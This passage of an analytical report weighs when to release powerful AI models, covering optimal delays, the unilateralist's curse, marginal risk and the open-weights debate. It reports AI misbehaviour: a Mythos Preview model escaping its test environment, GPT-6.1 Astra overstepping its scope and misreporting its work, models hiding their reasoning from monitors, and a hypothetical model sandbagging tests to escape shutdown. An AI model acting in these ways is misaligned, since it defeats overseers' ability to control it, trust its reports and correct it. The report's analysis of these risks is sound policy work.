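Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early release. If progress is very slow, people die while waiting and the risk hardly changes. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. The longest delays are justified when progress is moderate, because the risk then takes many years to fall and each year of waiting lowers it enough to be worthwhile.

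A critic in the paper's online discussion objects to how much risk remains in some of these cases. With a starting risk of 50% and yearly progress of 5%, the recommended release still has a 32% chance of killing everyone, because releasing then gives the highest life expectancy, 774 years. The objection is to using life expectancy as the goal, and waiting for safety progress doesn't answer it.

The delays also change with other assumptions. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful release would also be twice as good, the best delay is zero again.

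Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once superintelligence is ready, because researchers could then study the actual system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5% or less. He therefore favours developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before release ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This advice depends heavily on the model's assumption that the risk falls quickly at first.

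He also adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. The tests shorten the average wait in one scenario from 6.3 years to 4.2, and lengthen it in another from 3.9 years to 5.1. With these tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed release date. The plan's benefits depend on whether the people in charge would postpone a release after a failed test.

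Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could increase the danger. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or hardware might keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares two occasions when AI companies held back a language model. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and other harmful text. Starting in May, it released increasingly large versions, ending with the full model in November.

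The feared harms did not appear. This is some evidence that GPT-2 was safe to release, but it doesn't show whether the delay achieved anything. The Decoder suggests that the harms did not appear partly because alternatives had already become available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release was useful, since others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a precedent. The smaller versions also provided only limited evidence about the full model, because a larger model may have abilities that a smaller one lacks.

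In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for use in defensive cybersecurity. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let attackers crash any machine they could connect to. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

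The danger was therefore much better documented than GPT-2's, though most of the evidence came from Anthropic itself. The same ability can do good or harm depending on who uses it first, because a defender can repair a flaw that an attacker would exploit.

Giving only defenders access at first can make a later release safer even if nobody learns anything new about the model. Suppose defenders in the two-period example use the year to repair enough flaws to reduce the possible loss from 80 to 20. Releasing after that year is then worth 0.8 × (0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 20) = 5.6, compared with 1 for releasing immediately.

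Whether Anthropic's delay had this benefit depends on how many flaws defenders repaired before attackers had a comparable model. A known flaw is dangerous until somebody repairs it and users install the update, so counting the flaws found isn't enough to tell. The head start may also have been short. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that AI-generated security reports, once mostly worthless, had suddenly improved about a month earlier.

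Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before making models like Mythos widely available. This approach lets a developer learn from use without releasing the more dangerous model, but safeguards that hold on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one.

Holding back a model also carries risk. During internal use, an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured test environment and posted details of its method on public websites. A developer who keeps testing a dangerous model should count the risk of such accidents as a drawback of waiting.

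### GPT-6.1 Astra and fixed safety bars

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for reporting its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models, but this did not make up for the way it fell short on scope.

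A fixed bar is a limit on risk that a technology must meet however large its benefits are. Under the expected-value rule, the acceptable risk rises with the benefit. The two rules can lead to different decisions. For example, two hypothetical models might each cause a harm of 100, and the bar allows at most a 1% chance of that harm.

| Benefit if all goes well | Chance of harm | Expected value | Fixed bar | Expected-value rule |
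|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | +7.8 | hold back | release |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | -0.4 | release | hold back |

The bar blocks the more valuable model and lets through one that does harm on average. It gives the same answer as the expected-value rule only if it equals the break-even probability for the model being assessed.

Companies still have reasons to set a fixed bar for release. They can often measure how frequently a model exceeds its authority more reliably than they can estimate the total value of releasing it. Setting the bar in advance also makes it harder for a company to talk itself into a release by raising its estimate of the benefits as a deadline approaches. A fixed significance level for medicines has similar advantages.

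*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting limits to rule out unacceptable risks and also estimating the likelihood and size of both benefits and harms. It lists staged release among the ways to reduce risk.

Holding back a model that fails the bar may also be the best choice under the expected-value rule, because the company can improve it and release it later. Suppose a few months of further work would lower the value of the model with the benefit of 10 by 5%, but reduce its chance of harm from 2% to 0.5%. Releasing it then would be worth 0.95 × (0.995 × 10 - 0.005 × 100), or about 9.0, compared with 7.8 for releasing it now.

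## When several actors can release, and what release is compared with

If a developer holds back a technology that several others could release, it will still reach the public as soon as one of them goes ahead. This makes harmful releases more likely. It also changes what her own release should be compared with, because the technology might have come out without her.

### The unilateralist's curse

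In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia for hunting. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but one was enough, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, which is that when any one of several people can take an action alone, it will happen too often, even if all of them care only about the common good.

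In their model, each of N actors estimates the value of a release. Her estimate is the true value V plus a random error that doesn't depend on anyone else's, and she releases if the estimate is positive. The chance that at least one actor releases is

1 - F(-V)^N

where F(-V) is the chance that one actor's error is below -V, so that the release still looks bad to her. The table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 1.

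| Number of actors | True value -0.5 | True value -1 | True value -2 | True value -3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% | 3% |

Although nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards release, a release worth -1 happens 97% of the time when twenty actors can make it, because the most optimistic of them always decides. Good releases don't have this problem, since at least one of five actors is almost certain to go ahead if the true value is +1.

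Very harmful releases look safer in the table only because the standard error stays at 1. The probabilities depend on the true value divided by the standard error. If the true value is -100 and the standard error is 100, at least one of twenty actors will release 97% of the time, just as when the true value is -1 and the standard error is 1, but the damage will be a hundred times as great. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that estimates of tail risks vary this widely because there is little data about them, so people rely on models and reach very different conclusions.

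The same thing happens in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. If every bidder independently estimates an item's value, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. If the estimates have a standard error of 1, the highest of five is on average 1.16 above the true value, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above.

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, considers whether the curse explains a controversial experiment in which scientists built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, and published their work. If each of 100 scientists had a 1% chance of wrongly thinking such an experiment worthwhile, there would be a 63% chance that someone did it. But the curse applies only if the experiment did harm on balance, so the fact that one group acted alone doesn't show that it was wrong. Experts dispute whether the experiment did harm on balance. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall,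 in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, conclude that making such viruses remains technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of people.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The simplest way to do this is for them to share their evidence and reasoning. Sharing may not bring agreement, and it is impossible if the dispute is about whether to share dangerous information.

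An actor can also correct for the curse by herself, as a sensible bidder does by bidding less than her estimate. She works out what the release would be worth if she were the most optimistic person in the group. Suppose the true values of possible releases follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. An actor on her own should release whenever her estimate is positive, but each of two actors should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four at least 1. With four actors, this stricter threshold lowers the chance that someone makes a release worth -1 from 50% to 9%, and the chance that someone makes one worth +1 only from almost 100% to 94%. However, each actor has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to be equally strict.

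The remaining approach is to let the group decide. The table compares several rules for five actors, again with a standard error of 1.

| Rule | Chance of a release worth -1 | Chance of a release worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release alone | 58% | 99.99% |
| The tallest actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Release if the average estimate is positive | 1% | 99% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

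Bostrom and colleagues include the rule that the tallest actor decides to show that even an arbitrary choice of decision-maker removes the curse. They don't recommend it, since the tallest person may have poor judgement. Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. The most pessimistic person then decides, and more than half of the releases worth +1 never happen. In the United Nations Security Council, any one of the five permanent members can likewise veto a resolution.

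Groups have sometimes coordinated. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. National laws can coordinate actors within a country, but the same problem may recur between countries, since the most optimistic nation will then allow what the others forbid.

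It isn't obvious who should have a vote. Letting only people able to release a technology vote leaves out those who thought it was a bad idea and never developed it, as well as the far larger number who would live with the results. But Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding a nation that wants to vote but plans to release the technology whatever the outcome.

### What a vote on signs leaves out

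In the table, voting is nearly as good as averaging because everyone's errors come from the same bell curve. A person who votes against a release therefore usually thinks it is about as bad as the others think it is good. When one side's estimates are much larger than the other's, voting and averaging can give opposite answers.

If two assessors each expect a release to be worth +1 and a third expects -10, a majority vote favours release, but the average estimate is (1 + 1 - 10)/3, or about -2.7. The vote counts only the sign of each estimate, so it would be the same if the pessimist had said -0.1 or -10,000.

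The pessimist may be wrong. If release is worth +1 in that case, the possible loss is ten times the gain, so release breaks even when the probability that she is right is about 9%. Her colleagues can therefore overrule her only if they are more than about 91% sure that she is mistaken. Being in the majority doesn't by itself justify that much confidence, especially if the two optimists relied on the same safety test.

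Averaging also gives a single person a lot of power. If two assessors estimate +1, a third can make the average negative by reporting any number below -2. An assessor who dislikes the technology for some other reason could report -1,000 and block its release. A majority vote prevents this because it follows the median estimate, which doesn't move when an extreme estimate becomes more extreme.

Averaging is therefore best when the assessors are honest and about equally well informed. Voting is safer when they have reasons to exaggerate, and it loses little when the possible benefit and harm are of similar size. Deferring to one person makes sense if she has evidence that the others lack and that she can't easily share with them. Before using any of these methods, the group should find out why the estimates differ. If the pessimist has discovered a way for a virus to escape that her colleagues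 had missed, they should move most of the way to her estimate of -10, well past the average. If she misread a table, they should ignore her estimate.

### Objections to conformity

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle of conformity might have had bad results in the past, because much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas find it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They also worry that conformity would make it easier for already powerful groups, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, to hold together.

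One of their answers is that unilateral action may only look good in hindsight, perhaps because its successes were rarer but more extreme than its failures. Under the expected-value rule, that pattern counts in favour of unilateral action. If nine people acting alone each do harm of 1 and a tenth does good of 100, the net effect is a gain of 91.

They also suggest that the curse may have offset an even stronger pressure to conform. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, argues that this pressure still exists, since dissenters risk lawsuits, lost funding and worse. It concludes that people who oppose a release should point to specific harms rather than appeal to a general rule against acting alone. One reader replied that most earlier inventions would have arrived slightly later anyway, so a maverick changed only the timing, but some future inventions could do permanent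 damage. Another suggested, much as Bostrom and colleagues do, that people should think independently but act together, which keeps the benefits of disagreement.

Armstrong thinks the curse is real but that existing institutions often deal with it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer model predicts side effects, because many later tests are designed to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most where there is no later check, as with tail risks, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. His example is leaded petrol, which came out in the 1920s, when governments had little ability to control pollution.

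### "Someone else will release it anyway"

The more actors who could release a technology, the more confident each can be that another will. If twenty actors face a release worth -1, each can expect a 96% chance that at least one of the other nineteen will go ahead. Holding back would then prevent the release only 4% of the time, which can make it seem pointless.

To see what follows, suppose that a release has an expected benefit of 9.5 and an expected harm of 15, like the earlier gamble with a 5% chance of losing 300. Its expected value is -5.5 if nobody else would release the technology. Now let b be the share of the benefit that would happen anyway, and h the share of the harm. The effect of the release is

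(1 - b) × benefit - (1 - h) × harm

| Benefit that would happen anyway | Harm that would happen anyway | Effect of the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | -5.5 |
| 90% | 90% | -0.55 |
| 20% | 90% | +6.1 |
| 90% | 20% | -11.05 |

If others will release the technology with probability q, and their release would replace both the benefits and the harms of this one, then b and h both equal q. The effect of this release is multiplied by 1 - q, so it shrinks but keeps its sign. The argument that someone else will do it is therefore a reason to care less about the decision, whether the release would be beneficial or harmful.

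The sign of the net effect can change if different shares of the benefit and the harm would have happened anyway. The release is worth +6.1 if criminals already have a comparable tool and most honest users don't, but -11.05 if honest users already have what they need and the new product mainly helps criminals. So anyone who uses the argument to justify a release has to show that a larger share of the harm than of the benefit would have happened anyway.

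The developer can also still gain privately from the release. If she earns 1 by taking customers from a competitor, she might count the release as worth -0.55 + 1 = +0.45. But the competitor loses what she gains, so the total effect on everybody is still -0.55.

A developer may also believe that her rival's version would be more dangerous than hers. Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of releasing a version with the same benefit and twice the harm, but won't release it if she goes first. If she doesn't release, the expected value is 0.9 × (9.5 - 30), or -18.45. If she does, it is -5.5, so going first is better by about 13. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to build advanced AI, the people who most fear a disaster and least trust their rivals' safeguards have the strongest reason to go first.

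The reasoning is valid if the developer's beliefs are true. But her rival may believe that it is the safer one, and they can't both be. She must also be right that her release would prevent the rival's rather than add to it.

Finally, a company's own decision can change q. Releasing may persuade others to follow, and holding back may make it easier for them to do the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Each could then truthfully claim that its own release made little difference, although every company would have done better if all had held back.

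### Marginal risk

In AI policy, this comparison is usually called marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already possible without it. Even a dangerous ability adds little risk if anyone can already get it easily elsewhere. The dispute over open-weight AI models depends partly on measurements of marginal risk.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An assessor also has to choose a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list as options human performance, the technology of an earlier year, a company's previous model and a competitor's model. They found that at least six AI companies referred to competitors' models in their safety policies as of October 2025. OpenAI's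 policy at the time allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Williams and colleagues doubt that the overall risk would stay the same. A terrorist might not know about the competitor's model, might find it hard to use, or might do more damage with both models than with either alone. Accidents also tend to rise with the number of users. If a model gives bad medical advice, a second model that does the same harms additional people, however bad the first one is.

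The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects that nobody would excuse a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic just because another laboratory was equally careless. It argues that with three to ten leading AI developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reader replied with a calculation that assumes each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and that the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so.

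| Number of developers | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The post's author accepted the correction. But the example also shows a weakness in using marginal risk to assign responsibility. If each of three developers takes the other two as given, each finds that it adds 2.9 percentage points of risk. Together these come to less than 9 points, while the total risk is 89%, so most of the risk doesn't appear in anyone's assessment. The problem nearly disappears when risks are small. Three developers who each carry an independent 1% risk create a total risk of 2.97%, and each adds 0.98 points.

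Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's owner can correctly argue that he would have fallen ill even without the exposure there. Some courts hold all the owners liable anyway.

### How small additions become large

A regulator that looks only at marginal risk can also miss a rise in total risk if each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, compared with the technology already available. Thirty such releases could raise that chance by 3 percentage points. A developer could then get a dangerous model approved by releasing it as a series of slightly improved versions.

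The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends first setting a stable limit on how much total risk is tolerable. Another option is to compare releases with a baseline fixed at an earlier date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the technology of 2023 as an example, and criticises developers for not stating consistently which baseline they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees that a fixed standard is clearer, but notes that it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on.

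Which of the two kinds of baseline to use depends on the question. A developer who wants to know what her release will change should compare it with what is already available, while a regulator deciding whether the whole series of releases is acceptable should compare the series with the world before it began.

A small marginal risk isn't enough to justify a release, even for the developer. A model that barely differs from existing ones adds little risk, but it probably adds little benefit too. If the added benefit is worth 0.01 and the added expected harm is 0.02, the release does net harm on average, and thirty such releases would do thirty times as much.

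### Keeping a technology internal

So far, this report has compared release with the developer doing nothing. But a developer who decides against release often keeps the technology and uses it herself, which has its own risks.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, describes a debate about release inside both companies. More than two dozen unnamed sources told Axios that the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some want to keep future models for internal use only, while others want to stop training new ones. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or give misleading accounts of it.

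Unnamed sources who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, so the report doesn't show how common these views are. But there is public evidence that holding back a model doesn't remove its risks. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

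A developer should therefore compare at least three options: not building the model, using it only internally, and releasing it. Suppose that, compared with never building the model, internal use brings a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 4, while release brings a benefit of 9 and an expected harm of 10. Internal use is then worth -3, release -1, and not building the model 0, so not building it is best. Someone who compares only internal use and release will conclude that release does good, because it improves the result by 2. If the model already exists, deleting it or locking it away unused may still be worth close to 0, if nobody steals it.

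## The dispute over AI models with open weights

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most powerful models on their own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. Other companies publish their models' weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until a model works. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately or customise it, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that such releases do both good and harm, so the disagreement should be about how much of each.

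### What open weights allow

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Open weights let people who could never afford that adapt a model to a minority language or to writing medical notes, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists these benefits but also warns that users can remove a model's safeguards or train it further for harmful purposes. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this, but one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else.

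Developers can't undo the release of an open-weight model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts that model's downloads at more than 3 million a month. Websites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but not people who have already saved one. Developers can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

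Open models trail the best closed ones by less than they used to. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at under a year. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and published it for download on the 27th. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that the model cut the gap from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five months. These figures come mostly from general benchmarks, and the gap in any particular dangerous ability may differ.

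A shorter gap between closed and open models gives defenders less time to prepare. If a closed model finds flaws in software, as Claude Mythos Preview did, its developer may have only a few months to help people fix them before anyone can download a similar model.

### A calculation of lives lost and saved

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people who have basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, then estimated what would happen if developers published the weights of models that really had this ability. He compared this with a world in which such models exist only with closed weights and good safeguards.

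| Step | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Deaths in a pandemic like COVID-19 | about 30 million |
| Added chance of such a pandemic | "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year |
| Expected deaths | about 100,000 a year |
| Cost per death, including wider economic damage | $1 million to $10 million |
| Expected damage | $100 billion to $1 trillion a year |
| Ordinary benefits of open weights | probably smaller than the damage |
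| Effect on the risk of AI takeover | a reduction, probably worth more than the damage |

The expected deaths don't follow from the two figures above them, since 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt says that the estimate is very uncertain and that the harm is heavy-tailed, because some pandemics would be far worse than others and one attack might inspire more.

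The ordinary benefits include cheaper AI, more competition and more control for users. Greenblatt calculates that open weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1%, compared with selling access to the same model, to offset the damage. He doubts that they would, so at this point his total is negative.

That sign is less certain than it looks. At $1 million per death, 30,000 expected deaths a year amount to $30 billion in damage, or about 0.03% of world output. The benefits are also hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, and used research on related activities instead. One study projects that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. If open weights added a twentieth as much, the benefit would be about 0.11% of output, enough to offset the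 lower end of Greenblatt's range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. But most of an AI model's value would remain if people could use it only by paying, so only the value that would be lost counts as a benefit of open weights.

### How the risk of takeover changes the sign

Greenblatt worries most about AI takeover, in which AI systems far more capable than today's escape human control. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other dangers from AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. He thinks open weights reduce this risk because researchers outside the AI companies can study the models' inner workings and retrain them freely, and because the public learns sooner what AI can do.

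The reduction needn't be large. Out of 8 billion people, 100,000 is 0.00125%. If a year of open weights lowers the share of humanity that AI is expected to kill from 20% to 19.99875%, it prevents as many expected deaths as it causes. If the pandemic risk lasts for ten years, the reduction must be 0.0125 percentage points.

How hard this is to achieve depends on how dangerous AI is in the first place.

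| Share of people AI is expected to kill | Expected deaths | Reduction needed to save 100,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 1 part in 16,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 1 part in 800 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 1 part in 8 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | impossible |

Someone who accepts Greenblatt's other figures but thinks AI takeover is very unlikely should therefore oppose these releases, while someone as worried about takeover as he is may favour them. This reverses the usual positions, since people who fear AI takeover are often the most wary of open weights. Greenblatt agrees that the releases would probably not be worth the deaths if he expected governments and companies to handle the later risks well.

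A threshold this low is a problem because it applies in both directions. Greenblatt concedes that open weights could also increase the risk of takeover, for example by helping outside researchers make AI more capable. Suppose that open weights change the expected share of people who die by 0.01 percentage points, but nobody is sure in which direction. If a reduction is 60% likely, open weights save 160,000 lives on average, enough to outweigh the deaths they cause. If a reduction is 55% likely, they save only 80,000, which is not enough.

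The calculation uses sizes throughout, but its result depends on the sign of one effect, the change in the probability of a takeover. A takeover could cause such a large loss that even a slight change in its probability outweighs everything else, and nobody can measure a change of 1 in 80,000. Greenblatt says that he hasn't fully justified his view that the effect is to reduce this probability.

### Objections to the calculation

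One critic replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models. They mostly worked with much smaller ones, so developers could publish the small models, keep the large ones closed and still provide most of the research benefit. The critic added that small models would become dangerous later than large ones. Greenblatt answered that some researchers did use fairly large models and that more would as the tools improved. He thought there was a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter and some chance that they would matter a great deal. Under the expected-value rule, a small chance of a large benefit can be enough to justify release, because a 1% chance of lowering expected deaths by 0.125 percentage points is worth the same as a certain reduction of 0.00125 percentage points.

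Another critic doubted that many terrorists want to kill as many people as possible, since they could already do more damage than they do. Greenblatt agreed that this greatly reduces the risk, but he thought a few fairly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities as low as his. Someone else thought 0.1% was too low. Even if the true figure were 1%, expected deaths would be about 300,000 a year, or 0.004% of humanity. That would settle the comparison with ordinary benefits but barely affect the comparison with takeover.

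A more damaging objection is that a model might hide how dangerous it is by deliberately performing badly in its developer's tests. If the developer then published it, the model could copy itself between computers, and nobody could shut it down. A 1 in 80,000 chance that this leads to human extinction adds another 100,000 expected deaths.

Greenblatt doesn't recommend these releases, although he thinks they probably do more good than harm. He calls them a "large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and says a company that made such a release on its own would be acting aggressively. He would find the decision more legitimate if it came from an impartial body, such as a representative citizens' assembly. So a positive expected value isn't enough for him when the people who might die haven't agreed to the risk. He tells people who mainly fear AI takeover only that they shouldn't campaign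 against open weights at this level of ability.

### When the sign turns negative again

Greenblatt expects open weights to do more harm than good once models can significantly speed up AI research (perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast) or can survive and spread on their own. He is less sure about models that can speed up research into new biological weapons, but thinks publishing them would probably be bad too. He also opposes releases that reveal important new methods to competitors.

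AI has moved towards the first of these points since he wrote. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own AI tool, that an OpenAI model helped cut OpenAI's cost of serving its models by 20%, and that Kimi K3 designed a chip. These examples don't measure how fast algorithms are improving, so they don't show that any open model has passed that point. But if open models are only a few months behind closed models, they will pass it soon after closed models do.

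He counted greater public awareness of what AI can do among the benefits he hoped open models would bring. By July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies had publicly asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. Another open model probably adds less to that awareness now than it would have in 2025.

The harm may also be easier to reduce. Greenblatt wanted developers of open models to remove virology from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the data can be ten times as effective at preventing misuse as safeguards added after training. OpenAI was less successful with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how developers filter the data and what they remove. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it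 later.

### What OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They trained the model to stop refusing requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This is a better test than checking whether the published version refuses harmful requests, because an attacker would modify the model first.

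They compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on every cybersecurity test and on all but one of OpenAI's main biology tests; on that one it scored one point higher. On a set of outside biology tests, the two did about equally well.

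In biology, the altered model was generally a little more capable than the other open models. However, the researchers hadn't given those models the same training, so the true difference was probably smaller. They concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could already do, and said that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

These tests measure only part of the expected harm. In a simple model, the added harm in a year is

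number of attempts × added chance that each attempt succeeds × average harm of a success

Suppose that terrorists make ten attempts a year to start a pandemic, that a model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.03 percentage points, and that a success kills 30 million people. The model then causes 90,000 deaths a year on average. If news coverage raises the number of attempts to thirty, the model causes 270,000 deaths a year on average, although its test scores haven't changed.

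A capability test provides only indirect evidence of how much a model raises an attack's chance of success. Most of the tests of gpt-oss used harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack. Wallace and colleagues also point out that they judged models by their scores alone, although one model may be easier to retrain than another or make fewer false statements. They didn't estimate the number of attackers, the deaths from a successful attack or the benefits of publishing the model.

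Leaving out the benefits would be reasonable if the added harm were practically zero, because any real benefit would then justify the release. But a small difference in test scores could still mean many deaths. If gpt-oss added a hundredth of the danger in Greenblatt's calculation, it would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, or $1 billion to $10 billion of damage. The benefits might well outweigh that harm, but whether they do can't be determined from the tests.

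A test also measures the model at only one time, while the weights remain available indefinitely, and people may later find better ways to retrain the model or better software to use with it. Wallace and colleagues tried several such improvements and gained little, but they acknowledge that they may not have found the model's full capability. They also warn that a series of releases could raise the total risk to a high level even if each one seemed to add little.

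### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 alarmed American officials. According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), the White House considered restrictions that would cut off American access to Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

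The letter says that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. It argues against banning them because they lower costs, increase competition and help defenders find and fix weaknesses. It adds that closed models can fail too, and that relying on a few of them would create single points of failure.

All of these claims are about the signs of effects. The letter lists good effects and a bad one, but never estimates how large or how likely any of them is. Its claims are enough to show that closed models aren't automatically safe, but not that the most capable open models do more good than harm.

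The letter also asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard suits common harms such as fraud, which regulators can count, but not a rare pandemic. With an added chance of 0.33% a year, the average wait for the first one is 300 years, and that first clear demonstration of harm might kill 30 million people.

Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply through the company. He denied ever having supported a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do almost nothing to prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest concern is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, a concern that hardly depends on whether they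 publish the weights.

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights help competition and give customers more control. He disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, a sufficiently capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. In software, a defender can sometimes repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Open weights help both attackers and defenders in both fields, so knowing which effects are good and which are bad isn't enough to tell whether open weights do good overall.

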